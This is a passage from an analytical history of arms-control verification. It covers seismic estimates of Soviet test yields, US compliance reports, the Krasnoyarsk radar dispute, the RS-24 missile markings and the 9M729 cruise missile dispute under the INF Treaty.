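The value of b determines how quickly magnitude rises with yield, and a depends largely on the rock at and beneath the test site. The United States had released the yields of some of its Nevada tests, so seismologists could estimate both values there. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gave the relationship for larger Nevada explosions as log10(yield) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95. Rearranged, this gives a = 3.96 and b = 0.80. A tenfold increase in yield therefore adds 0.8 to the magnitude, and an error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third.

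The Nevada value of a is wrong for the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, attributes the difference to the rock beneath the two sites. Nevada lies in a geologically young and active region, where hot and possibly partly molten rock deep below the surface absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The rock under the Soviet site is old, cold and solid, and transmits the waves strongly, so an explosion there produces a larger magnitude than one of the same yield in Nevada. Seismologists correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from the Soviet magnitude before applying the Nevada formula, which is the same as raising a.

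The largest Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk had a magnitude of about 5.8 just after the limit took effect and about 6.2 some years later. The table uses Evernden and Marsh's Nevada formula with four different site corrections.

| Site correction | Value of a | Magnitude expected from 150 kilotons | Yield implied by magnitude 6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Nevada rock) | 3.96 | 5.70 | about 630 kilotons |
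| 0.20 (US government, 1977) | 4.16 | 5.90 | about 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 4.31 | 6.05 | about 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh, for Semipalatinsk) | 4.41 | 6.15 | about 173 kilotons |

With the government's correction, a test of magnitude 6.2 was more than twice the legal limit. With a correction of 0.45, it was about 15 percent over, well within the method's uncertainty.

According to Evernden and Marsh, Defense Department studies had shown the difference between the sites by the early 1970s, but the government did not accept it until 1977. It then chose a correction of 0.20 without saying why, although researchers had presented evidence for at least 0.40. Evernden was not neutral, since he had argued for a larger correction in a 1977 report for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, but he and Marsh could support their case with several independent methods.

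One method used Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and are much less affected by the hot rock under Nevada. For 33 Soviet explosions, the uncorrected P-wave formula gave yields three to four times higher than the Rayleigh waves did. Removing this difference required a correction of about 0.45 at Semipalatinsk and 0.35 at Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet test site in the Arctic. The travel times of P waves through the rock at Semipalatinsk also implied about 0.45. Another method, based on how the rock weakened different frequencies, gave 0.35, plus or minus 0.1.

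The official correction also conflicted with other US intelligence. Press reports quoted National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' joint assessments, which put the warheads on several new Soviet missiles at 300 to 600 kilotons. Five large Soviet tests before 1976 had magnitudes of 6.4 to 6.5. A correction of 0.20 gives these tests yields of 600 to 800 kilotons, which match no known purpose for a Soviet warhead, while a correction of 0.35 gives 400 to 500. If the Soviet Union tested the warheads at full yield, the government's estimates of warhead yields and test yields could not both have been right.

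Government scientists were also divided. Internal documents at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, had found no evidence of Soviet cheating on the test limit. The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, repeated this view to Congress in March 1985, a month after Reagan's directive had confirmed the finding of a "likely violation."

Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh estimated that five large explosions had yields between about 155 and 195 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. They suggested that the true correction might be larger, or that local rock or a small error in the formula had distorted the result. They also argued that testing at 175 instead of 150 kilotons would have given the Soviet Union no technical advantage.

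A wrong site correction shifts every estimate in the same direction, but each measurement also has random error. The US government put the overall uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that the true yield should lie between half and twice the best estimate in 95 cases out of 100. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* presents the sceptics' view that this uncertainty made the treaty basically unverifiable, since a test of 150 kilotons could occasionally register as 300.

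The Office of Technology Assessment argued that a cheat could not exploit random error. A government planning an illegal test cannot know in advance whether the error will make the test look smaller or larger, and each further illegal test increases the chance that one will appear as a clear violation. The office also thought seismology could estimate yields more precisely than to within a factor of two. Three independent methods, each uncertain by a factor of two, give a combined uncertainty of a factor of about 1.5. Combining methods does not remove the error from a mistaken site correction, which the parties could correct only by measuring explosions of known yield at the Soviet site.

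The office found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same methods put roughly as many American tests over the limit. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half the estimates will come out slightly high. Statistical studies of the whole series of Soviet tests concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with the treaty. The office's study was not wholly independent of Evernden's work, because he took part in its workshops, but specialists from the weapons laboratories and the Defense Department did too.

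By then the government was revising its method. In May 1986 Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told a House intelligence subcommittee that the essential conclusion of Evernden's 1977 report had held up. He apparently added that the government had recently changed its position to match, although censors cut some of the words from the released testimony. The following year Evernden and Marsh wrote that the government was only then moving towards the proper correction.

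In a 1987 directive, which the U.S. Department of State later published, Reagan acknowledged that officials were reviewing their methods for estimating Soviet yields. He decided that "with our existing knowledge" the finding of a likely violation should still stand, and asked for preliminary results by 17 April. The public report of March 1987 repeated the finding. The existing knowledge was a weak basis for continuing to accuse the Soviet Union, because the accusation depended on the method under review.

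The two governments eventually dealt with the problem by taking measurements at each other's test sites, and in 1988 each measured one of the other's explosions at close range. The American technique, CORRTEX, uses an electrical cable in a hole beside the nuclear device. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. A new protocol provided for verification, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. In the 2025 edition, the U.S. Department of State raised the concern that Russia had conducted supercritical tests, which involve a self-sustaining chain reaction, without giving the notice the treaty requires. It did not accuse Russia of exceeding 150 kilotons.

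### What the public can check

Modern entries follow a standard layout: the finding, the conduct behind it, an analysis against the treaty text and an account of efforts to resolve the matter. The extracts in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) show how this worked for the 9M729, the Russian cruise missile at the centre of the INF dispute. The INF Treaty applied to a cruise missile that met four criteria:

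- it was ground-launched;
- it fitted the treaty's definition of a cruise missile;
- it was designed to deliver a weapon;
- its range was between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

The State Department described two groups of flight tests at the Kapustin Yar range. In one, Russia fired the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles not intended for use on land. In the other, it fired the missile from a mobile ground launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each group could look lawful on its own. The tests showed a violation only if both groups involved the same missile, so the crucial task for US intelligence was to identify the missile used in each.

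The public text does not explain how the agencies did this. The department wrote that it had determined, "based on U.S. intelligence assessments," that the missile met all four criteria, and left further information to a classified annex. Readers can follow the legal reasoning but have to trust the government on the most important fact. In *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, an analysis of a later edition, the Federation of American Scientists likewise complained that the department offered little evidence for its charges.

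A public report can omit an issue for diplomatic reasons as well as to protect intelligence. The White House limited the public report of February 1985 to issues the United States had already raised with the Soviet Union. The classified report covered everything the Verification Committee had analysed, except that officials could brief Congress separately on especially sensitive intelligence. An issue could therefore be missing from the public version simply because American diplomats had not yet raised it.

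### The 2019 dispute over Iran

The 2019 edition tested the rule that the intelligence chief must agree to the report. According to Reuters' *Dispute flares among U.S. officials over Trump administration Iran arms control report*, the department posted a public version on its website in April, removed it and restored it the next day without explanation. Five sources told Reuters that intelligence agencies and some State Department officials feared the text politicised the assessments of Iran.

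The public version of the report had shrunk from 45 pages to 12. The department had replaced its usual country assessments under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with five paragraphs on "country concerns." It wrote that Iran's retention of an archive from its old nuclear weapons programme raised questions about whether it planned to resume the work, and that resuming the work or keeping undeclared nuclear material would violate the treaty. It gave no evidence that Iran had done either. A congressional aide called this "piling inference upon inference." The department also did not mention that US intelligence agencies and the IAEA had judged that Iran ended the programme in 2003 and was complying with the 2015 nuclear agreement.

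Three of Reuters' sources said the short text resulted from a disagreement between Yleem Poblete, the assistant secretary whose office drafted the report, and Andrea Thompson, her superior. Two said Poblete had wanted to include news stories and opinion pieces, whereas the report normally relies on legal analysis of intelligence. A former official said a draft of the public version had contained classified information. The department did not comment on Poblete's role or the dispute. It defended the judgment on Iran as the result of a careful assessment and promised a fuller version after a declassification review.

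The Democratic chairmen of three House committees disputed this explanation in a letter of 16 May to Secretary of State Mike Pompeo (U.S. Congress, 2019). They had found dozens of paragraphs in the classified annex that the department had already marked as unclassified, and which therefore hardly needed a declassification review. Many were similar to passages in earlier public editions. The chairmen also complained that the public text had no meaningful discussion of Russia or the United States. They asked for a briefing and documents within a week, but the department missed the deadline (Mohammed and Landay, 2019).

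The House Foreign Affairs Committee's press statement accompanying the letter, *Schiff, Engel, and Smith Demand Briefing and Documents* (2019), says that the department had prepared the report with the required concurrence from the intelligence side. If so, concurrence did not prevent the dispute. That is not very surprising, because an intelligence chief can object to a false statement, but most of the April text's alleged faults were omissions and hypothetical statements that were not strictly false.

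The department published the full report on 22 August, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*. The same day, Rosen (2019) reported in *Sources say Pompeo Aides 'Softened' Iran Report Despite Signals Intelligence* that Pompeo's aides had weakened the sections on Iran, the opposite of the accusation made about the April text. US officials told him that an earlier draft had described intercepted communications about Iranian attempts to buy items associated with nuclear weapons and nuclear submarines. The published version mentioned only "concerns" and the old archive. Both accusations relied on unnamed officials, and both could be true, since the April text may have exaggerated a threat on thin evidence while the August text left out better evidence. The aides may have wanted to protect the source of the intercepts or to moderate the charge, and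 the public text doesn't show which.

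## How the joint commission handled disputes that the reports made public

US and Soviet delegates to the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) had been discussing compliance complaints for nine years when the first compliance report appeared in January 1984. They met in private, but the US government had already published two summaries of the disputes, in February 1978 and July 1979. The State Department issued the second while the Senate was considering SALT II. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) reprints the second summary with testimony from Sidney Graybeal, the first US commissioner, and his successor, Robert Buchheim, who both testified in secret that September. The committee published a censored transcript in November.

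### Disputes of the 1970s

The United States first raised compliance questions in the SCC in early 1975, at a special session it had requested and the Soviet side had readily accepted. By July 1979 the United States had raised eight matters and the Soviet Union six. The table, based on the State Department's account, summarises the American questions.

| What the United States questioned | How the matter ended |
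|---|---|
| New silos at Soviet missile bases | The United States accepted that they were launch-control posts and closed the matter in early 1977 |
| Growing concealment of weapons programmes in 1974 | By early 1975 the concealment no longer seemed to be spreading |
| The SS-19 missile, larger than the "light" missile it replaced | The parties moved the question to the SALT II talks, where they agreed on weight limits |
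| An air-defence radar, part of the SA-5 system, that seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles | The activity stopped |
| Inaccurate notice that the Soviet Union had dismantled extra anti-missile test launchers | The United States asked for more care in future |
| A new anti-missile radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula | The radar stayed, and the parties clarified which places counted as test ranges |
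| Late dismantling of old missile launchers | The Soviet Union admitted the delay and finished the work |
| A large net over a test silo | The Soviet Union denied that the rules applied, but removed the net |

The Soviet Union changed its conduct as the United States wanted in the disputes over the concealment, the SA-5 radar, the late dismantling and the net. In the other four cases, the United States accepted an explanation, agreed on a clearer rule or only registered its objection.

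The SA-5 case was one of the more serious disputes. The Soviet Union had a huge network of air-defence missiles, and if it could adapt them to shoot down long-range missiles, it might gain the nationwide defence that the ABM Treaty banned. For that reason, the treaty also banned testing air-defence equipment in an anti-missile role. In 1973 and 1974, US intelligence saw signs that an SA-5 radar was tracking ballistic missiles as they came down towards a Soviet anti-missile test range.

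The Soviet delegation replied that the Soviet Union had tested no air-defence radar in this way, and that the treaty did not restrict the use of such radars for safety or measurement at test ranges. The United States had itself announced this exemption in April 1972, in a unilateral statement interpreting the treaty. Graybeal thought the statement might have hurt the American case. But the radar activity stopped soon afterwards, without any Soviet admission.

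In the dismantling case, the Soviet side did admit a fault, before the United States could complain. Under the Interim Agreement, it could put more than 740 missile launchers on submarines only if it dismantled older launchers to compensate. Procedures that the SCC worked out in 1974 allowed four months for this from the day a new submarine left for sea trials. In early 1976 the Soviet Union missed the deadline for 41 launchers. It predicted that it would finish by 1 June and agreed to start no more sea trials of such submarines until it had.

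The State Department wrote that the Soviet Union then met both conditions, but the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson, citing CIA documents, wrote that it did not finish until October. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee only that the Soviets had "eventually" got back on schedule. He called the delay a clear violation of the commission's procedures and the only violation he knew of. He did not believe that the Soviet Union had ever had too many working launchers, and Raymond McCrory of the CIA said there was no evidence that it had.

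Graybeal considered only one Soviet complaint real and legitimate, which was about the shelters over American missile silos. From 1973, while strengthening its Minuteman silos, the United States covered them with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, almost four times as large as any it had used before. Between four and twelve silos had shelters at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviet delegation said this could amount to deliberate concealment, which the Interim Agreement banned. The Americans replied that the shelters were only there to keep out the weather.

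In early 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half, while maintaining that it had complied all along. The Soviet delegation said that the smaller shelters still hindered its monitoring. In November 1978 it raised the issue again in the SALT II talks, because the shelters made it harder to tell silos for single-warhead Minuteman missiles from those for the multiple-warhead version. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and the parties included a ban on shelters that impede verification in SALT II.

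In both the SA-5 and Minuteman cases, a government changed what it was doing while denying that it had done anything wrong. Privacy probably made this easier, since neither government had to explain the change to its own public. Both sides also raised complaints in the commission. Buchheim said that compliance took up only a small fraction of the commission's time, and that the Soviet side insisted on discussing roughly as many American practices as Soviet ones. Graybeal suspected that the Soviets had raised the state of 177 obsolete American launchers, some of which the US government had already sold, partly to keep the number of complaints even.

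### Publicity before the compliance reports

The SCC's privacy made it harder to reassure Americans that the system was working. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, had written in *Reader's Digest* that the Soviet Union was flagrantly violating its agreements. Graybeal thought Laird had exaggerated. But Senator Edmund Muskie pointed out that people were more likely to believe a specific charge with no specific answer than a general assurance that the SCC had resolved everything.

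Buchheim was more worried about the effect of public accusations on the Soviet government. He said its delegates would tolerate almost any language in private, including talk of cheating, but did not take it well "out in the street." He expected fairly good Soviet behaviour if Americans moderated what they said in public.

The Soviet side had objected to publicity, complaining about press articles that appeared before the special session of 1975 and, in March 1978, about the US government's first published summary. The Americans replied that they needed to keep the public informed. By July 1979 the Soviet side had not formally raised the matter again, although the commission had continued to meet and discussed a new Soviet complaint, about American radars, after October 1978.

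Publishing a summary therefore did not stop the commission from working. But the 1979 paper mostly described disputes that the two sides had already settled or moved elsewhere, and the State Department did not use it to declare the Soviet Union a violator. The compliance reports contained accusations about disputes that were still open. The 1983–1989 dispute over a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, is the best test of what difference this made.

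### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty restricted large radars because they would take longer to build than any other part of a nationwide missile defence. A country that already had suitable radars inland could add interceptors later and leave its rival little time to respond. The treaty therefore required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a party's territory and face outward, so that they could detect an attack but could not track missiles over the interior or guide interceptors towards them.

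An agreed statement attached to the treaty dealt with powerful phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. It applied to any radar whose average power in watts, multiplied by the area of its antenna in square metres, exceeded three million. The parties could deploy such radars for only five purposes:

- as part of a permitted anti-missile site;
- at an anti-missile test range;
- for early warning, in accordance with the siting rule;
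- for tracking objects in space;
- as national technical means of verification.

Radars for tracking objects in space or for verification could stand anywhere and face in any direction, so whether a radar broke the rule might depend on what it was for.

In the early 1980s the United States detected a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border and faced north-east across some 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. According to Podvig and Woolf, the Soviet Union chose the site for convenience, which apparently mattered more to it than the treaty. American officials first raised the radar with the Soviet government in July 1983 and took it up in the SCC the same year.

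The Soviet government replied that the radar would track objects in space. It also proposed a definition of the country's "periphery" that would have made the site lawful for an early-warning radar, though a radar for tracking objects in space would not have needed that definition.

The American case against the Soviet explanation relied on geometry. The instructions for a US delegation in 1988, which the official documentary series Foreign Relations of the United States prints as *National Security Decision Directive 313*, list the arguments that American officials had used:

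- The radar's face was tilted to watch the horizon, where incoming missiles would appear, and not to look up at satellites.
- It could not follow Soviet spacecraft during launch or landing from the test ranges then in use.
- It would only occasionally have a chance to track satellites in medium or high orbits, and other Soviet radars could do this better.
- It resembled radars that the Soviet side had itself described as early-warning radars.
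- It filled a major gap in Soviet coverage against missile attack.

The last two points explained what the radar was for, while the others showed only that it would track objects in space poorly. Together they made a strong case that it was an early-warning radar in the wrong place. They did not show that the Soviet Union was building a nationwide defence, although the administration repeatedly suggested that it might be. Podvig and Woolf conclude that the radar was unsuitable for directing such a defence and that its military significance was doubtful.

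The United States made the accusation public in January 1984, about six months after the first discussions. Construction continued, and the White House reported in March 1987 that the outside of the radar had appeared complete by 1986. Reagan expressed his concerns about Soviet compliance to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, at their summits in 1985 and 1986. In February 1987 the Senate called on the Soviet Union to dismantle the radar in a near-unanimous resolution.

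Later that year the Soviet government tried to support its explanation by letting three members of the US Congress visit the site. The visitors said that the radar's location and orientation conflicted with the treaty, and doubted that it would be much use for tracking objects in space. But they largely agreed that it would not be suitable for directing a missile defence. Viktor Koltunov, who had represented Moscow in the SCC, told Podvig in a 2002 interview that Soviet representatives also had to concede there that the radar was poorly suited to space tracking.

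By 1988 the two sides had few facts left to argue about. The Soviet Union had slowed or halted construction of the radar, and had suggested either a freeze or converting it to another use. The United States insisted on demolition. The Soviet Union said that American radars in Greenland and Britain violated the treaty, but the United States rejected any trade involving them.

The United States and the Soviet Union had to review the ABM Treaty every five years, and they held the third review in 1988. The American delegation's instructions, published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, were to keep the meeting to a week, avoid technical discussions, and ask only what the Soviet Union would do to correct the violation. For the Krasnoyarsk radar, an acceptable correction meant demolishing the transmitter and receiver buildings and blowing up their foundations.

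The delegation was also to warn that the United States would have to consider declaring a material breach if the Soviet Union would not satisfy American concerns, and to say that the radar made it impossible to conclude a START agreement. If the Soviet side agreed to dismantle the radar, it could have a joint statement and possibly an SCC session that autumn to clear up other disputes. Otherwise the United States preferred to skip the commission's usual second session that year. The administration was now offering the commission's technical discussions as a reward for a settlement, although in the 1970s they had been a way of reaching one.

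The Soviet government did not change its position at the review. American officials reportedly told their Soviet counterparts that START would be difficult to complete and to get through the Senate while the radar remained. Gorbachev wanted nuclear disarmament to succeed, and by 1989 the START negotiators had made progress. That September, he agreed in a letter to President George H. W. Bush to dismantle the radar. The Soviet Union thus conceded the violation more than five and a half years after the first public finding.

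### Whether publicity harmed the commission

Critics of the Reagan administration thought it had ruined a commission that worked. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, a December 1986 opinion article by a former employee of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, makes the accusation most directly. According to the article, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger ordered the US commissioner, General Richard Ellis, to use the SCC only to accuse the Soviet Union and forbade him to explore questionable practices with Soviet delegates. The writer believed that opponents of arms control did not want the facts, because they might clear the Soviet Union. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse*, a study of the commission, also argues that the administration heavily downplayed the commission's role between 1981 and 1985, and adds that allegations of cheating in the press made useful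 discussion harder.

Weinberger viewed the commission's record very differently, calling it "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept" in 1985. The White House made the same case more soberly in 1987, telling Congress that the Soviet Union had not corrected its violations despite extensive exchanges in the SCC and elsewhere. The Soviet Union later agreed to dismantle the radar after years of public accusations, which seemed to support the administration's policy.

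Both sides exaggerated. Weinberger's description does not fit the 1970s, when Soviet practices changed after several American complaints. The Los Angeles Times article claims that the SCC satisfactorily resolved all the disputes of that decade, but the parties dealt with the SS-19 and finally ended the argument over Minuteman shelters in the SALT II talks. It also claims that the commission stopped resolving disputes under Reagan, but in June 1985 the two governments reached a common understanding, probably through the SCC, about operating air-defence and anti-missile equipment at the same time while missiles were in flight. Reagan had called such Soviet activity a probable violation four months earlier. The understanding was a real settlement, although it left out two other forms of the practice that the Americans were still complaining about in 1988.

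The commission also kept meeting. It opened its 16th session in August 1979 and had held its 34th by the time of the 1988 review, or about two a year, the required minimum. The number of sessions is little evidence of the quality of the discussions, and on that point the 1988 instructions support the critics. In them, the administration told its negotiators to avoid technical discussion, although by then it had been arguing about Krasnoyarsk for five years and may reasonably have thought there was little left to discuss.

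The United States tried private talks on Krasnoyarsk for only six months before going public, whereas the commission had discussed the launch-control silos for about two years before the United States closed that case. More time probably would not have saved the radar talks, however. The Soviet Union could easily switch off the SA-5 radar or take down a net, but US objections had not led it to demolish a new installation in any of the eight earlier cases. The closest comparison is the Kamchatka radar, which the United States allowed to stay after agreeing that the site was a test range. A similar reinterpretation could not have made Krasnoyarsk acceptable to the administration.

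Public pressure did not work quickly either. In the three years after the first public finding, the Soviet Union kept building the radar until it looked finished from the outside. It changed course under a leader who wanted new treaties, and after the United States had made the radar an obstacle to one of them. The radar did not block every treaty, since the INF Treaty entered into force in June 1988 while the radar was still standing.

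Publicity may have mattered mainly because of the Senate. A president could tell Gorbachev that the Senate might reject START over the radar, and after a vote of 93 to 2 the warning was believable. The senators knew about the radar partly because the administration had reported on it year after year. Podvig and Woolf think the public evidence, including the congressional visit, helped persuade the Soviet Union to admit the violation, but that both governments' wish to preserve arms control was decisive. The chronology supports them, since the public finding helped put pressure on the Soviet government only once that government wanted something the Senate could refuse.

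The administration's distrust of the SCC probably did more harm in disputes where the rule itself was unclear. The SALT II rule on encrypting missile test data, for example, did not specify which data the other side needed. The two governments could settle that only by discussing it, and a commissioner who could only make accusations would have been little help. Even a willing commissioner would have found it difficult, because the United States could reveal what it was able to intercept by telling the Soviets which signals it needed. Graybeal had warned in 1979 that, for this reason, these discussions would be among the most dangerous under SALT II.

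### A missile with a red box

In 2007 START's joint commission dealt with a Russian missile that might well have led to a public accusation, but the two governments used paint to settle the matter.

Russia was retiring its old multiple-warhead missiles, and the only intercontinental missile it was still producing, the Topol-M, carried one warhead. It therefore faced a steep fall in the number of warheads it could deliver from land. START ruled out the obvious solution of putting several warheads on the Topol-M, because it prohibited increasing the number of warheads on an existing type of missile. A party could introduce a new type with more warheads only if it differed substantially from existing types. Without this condition, a government could have avoided the limit by renaming an old missile.

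According to Podvig and Woolf, Russia in effect did this. In 2007 it tested a Topol-M with multiple warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. They argue that this would normally have counted as a militarily significant violation, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it could not otherwise have deployed. By that measure it was more serious than the Krasnoyarsk radar.

The missile also created a practical problem for inspectors, who would normally distinguish a new type by visible differences related to how it worked. The RS-24 and the Topol-M were essentially identical. The commission agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher distinctively, with paint or something similar, and attach a red-painted box to the front of the missile's container. The markings let inspectors tell the two missiles apart, but they did not change the missile itself, so they did not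 answer the objection that the RS-24 was a Topol-M with more warheads.

The United States never raised the RS-24 as a formal compliance concern. Podvig and Woolf infer that this was a political decision, and that both governments knew the missile could be considered a violation. They don't explain the decision, but START was due to expire in December 2009, so there may have seemed little point in starting a major dispute. Because of the apparent gap in the compliance reports from 2006 to 2009, the administration also didn't have to take a public position on the missile while the commission was working out the markings. The State Department did publish the commission's December 2007 statement, including the description of the red-painted section.

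## The cruise missile and New START disputes, 2013 to 2026

Russia began flight-testing a cruise missile in 2008, the year after START's commission settled the question of the RS-24. The United States later called the missile a violation of the INF Treaty. American officials watched the tests for about five years before they raised the missile with Russia, and the treaty's joint commission, the SVC, did not discuss it until late 2016. Two US administrations failed to resolve the dispute through diplomacy, and the treaty collapsed in August 2019.

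### Why two lawful-looking tests made a violation

The INF Treaty did not ban missiles on ships and aircraft, and a party could test them from land. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), the launcher had to be fixed, located at a test site, used only for testing and visibly different from the launcher of a ground-based missile.

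According to Coats, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia used this exception as cover for the 9M729, making the long flights from a fixed launcher first and the flights of less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher afterwards. The legal argument had three steps:

1. The long flights showed that the missile had a range the treaty banned for ground-launched weapons.
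2. The flights from a mobile launcher showed that Russia meant to base the missile on land, so the exception for naval and air-launched missiles did not apply.
3. The treaty covered missiles by type, so every 9M729 was illegal, however far that particular missile had flown, and so was every launcher of the type that fired it.

The short flights could not make the missile lawful. The treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance to which a party had tested it, but a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover in its "standard design mode" before running out of fuel. A cruise missile that came down after 450 kilometres with fuel left might therefore still have a prohibited range. This definition also made the analysts' work harder. A cruise missile can change direction and altitude in flight, so one test rarely shows how far it could go, and analysts also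 need estimates of its weight and fuel.

According to Podvig and Woolf, the United States by all indications had convincing evidence that the same missile flew in both sets of tests. It shared that evidence with some NATO allies but never released it to Russia or the public.

The order of the tests may explain why the United States took so long to complain. Rose Gottemoeller, then an under secretary of state, told a House committee in December 2015 that the government had known since 2008 that Russia was testing a cruise missile. At first the government could not tell that the missile was ground-launched, and Russia was free to develop new cruise missiles for ships or aircraft.

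In 2014, two Republican senators, Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte, asked whether the Obama administration had kept quiet to avoid endangering New START, which the Senate approved in 2010. The Congressional Research Service thought the government probably needed data from more than a few launches to reach a confident judgment. The public record does not settle the matter, because Coats did not say when Russia first used the mobile launcher.

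Ford notes that in each compliance report from 2010 to 2013, the State Department wrote that there had been no INF "issues raised" in the intervening period. That may have been literally true, since American diplomats first raised the missile with Russia in May 2013. But the administration had mentioned its concerns to members of Congress in late 2011, and an ordinary reader of the 2012 or 2013 report would have concluded that it had none.

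### From a private approach to withdrawal

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2013 | US officials raise the missile with Russia in private |
| January 2014 | The United States briefs its NATO allies |
| July 2014 | The State Department publishes a finding of violation without naming the missile; President Obama writes to President Putin |
| November 2016 | The SVC discusses the dispute for the first time |
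| Late 2017 | The United States publicly names the missile as the 9M729; the SVC meets again in December |
| October 2018 | President Trump announces that the United States will leave the treaty |
| November 2018 | Coats publicly describes the two kinds of test |
| December 2018 | The United States declares Russia in material breach |
| 2 February 2019 | Both governments suspend their participation, and the United States gives six months' notice of withdrawal |
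| 2 August 2019 | The treaty ends |

A former State Department official recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2020) raising the missile more than 20 times between 2013 and 2016 with Russian counterparts, who never acknowledged that it existed. The White House (2019) counted more than 30 meetings between the two governments in nearly six years.

Few of these discussions took place in the SVC, which had not met since 2000. Either party could call a session without the other's agreement, so the United States could have done so in 2013. Podvig and Woolf think keeping the issue outside the SVC for so long, and releasing information piecemeal, made constructive discussion harder. An earlier session would probably have achieved little unless the American delegation had brought more evidence. The commission made no known progress even in December 2017, after the United States had named the missile.

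The SVC also had no inspectors to send, because the treaty's on-site inspections had ended in May 2001. Since then, each party had relied on its own satellites and other sensors. Even the old inspections would have been imperfect, because the negotiators had designed them to confirm the destruction of missiles that existed in the 1980s, not to measure the range of a new one.

The Obama administration also made a settlement harder because it wanted Russia to return to compliance but apparently expected it to admit a violation first, even an inadvertent one. Russian officials replied that they did not know what Russia was supposed to have done. In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, by contrast, both governments knew which radar was at issue, where it stood and which way it faced.

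The public finding may have delayed Russia's deployment of the missile. In December 2015, when Russia had not yet deployed it, Gottemoeller told Congress that Russia knew its programme "has been exposed" and could not pursue it freely without confirming the charge to the world. Press reports later dated the first deployment to December 2016, so any restraint lasted little more than two years after the public finding. By late 2018 Russia had several battalions of the missiles. Russia may also just have needed that time to finish its tests, which it completed by 2015, and to start production.

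### Russia's denial

At first, Russian officials said they had investigated the American complaint and considered the case closed. In September 2014, at the first meeting after the public finding, they protested that the United States had given them no details to support it. They also made their own accusations about American weapons.

The US government rejected the complaint about details. In the 2017 compliance report the State Department said it had given Russia "more than enough information" to identify the missile, and listed the Russian designation of the vehicle that carried the launcher, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. Podvig and Woolf think Russia almost certainly knew which missile was at issue, but say the United States had not formally told Russia the missile's designation or the nature of the alleged violation. Their claim about the nature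 of the violation is hard to reconcile with the department's list, because by giving Russia the test coordinates the United States indicated fairly clearly what it objected to. Russia therefore exaggerated when it said it had seen no details, but its complaint that it had seen no proof was fair, because the United States withheld the evidence that one missile had flown in both sets of tests.

After the United States named the 9M729, Russia admitted that the missile existed and defended it as lawful. In November 2018, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov described it as an upgraded missile for the Iskander-M mobile launcher system. He said Russia had fired it to its maximum range on 18 September 2017, and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres.

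His figure was consistent with the American account, since the United States agreed that Russia had never flown the missile more than 500 kilometres from its mobile launcher. The two countries disagreed about the earlier flights from the fixed launcher. Russia apparently maintained that those flights had involved a different missile, while Coats complained that Russia refused to answer any questions about them.

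In January 2019 Russia offered to display the 9M729 missile and demonstrate that it could not reach the prohibited range, if the United States would do something similar for its missile-defence launchers in Romania. The United States replied that Russia had to destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting equipment. Eight days later Russia showed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés. Russian officials said that the missile was slightly longer than an older model, the 9M728, because it carried a larger warhead and guidance system, and that the extra length did not add range.

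American and NATO officials did not attend the display, and US officials objected that they could not determine the missile's range from a canister. A demonstration flight would not have settled much either, since an operator can fly a cruise missile for less than its full range. American specialists would have needed to examine the fuel tank and engine, and to have a way to confirm that the missile was the one from the fixed launcher.

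### The disclosure problem

Publishing detailed secret evidence of a violation helps persuade other governments and gives the accused government something specific to answer. It also reveals what the accuser's satellites, sensors or agents can discover, which helps the accused hide future violations. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Acton (2014) accepts that sharing intelligence creates risks for both intelligence agencies and international verification bodies, but considers it critical to effective verification.

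The less sensitive details about the 9M729 came out first. The coordinates of a test reveal that the United States observed it, which Russia would have assumed anyway. Proving that two flights involved the same missile would have revealed more. American officials would have had to show which features they could recognise, and if those were radio signals or the missile's shape in flight, Russia could have changed or concealed them in later programmes. If the proof came from a person inside the Russian design bureau, publishing it might have exposed that person. The Diplomat's *Revealed US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggests that the test pattern partly explains why the Obama administration released no "smoking gun". There may never have been a single picture of a mobile launcher firing a missile to a forbidden distance.

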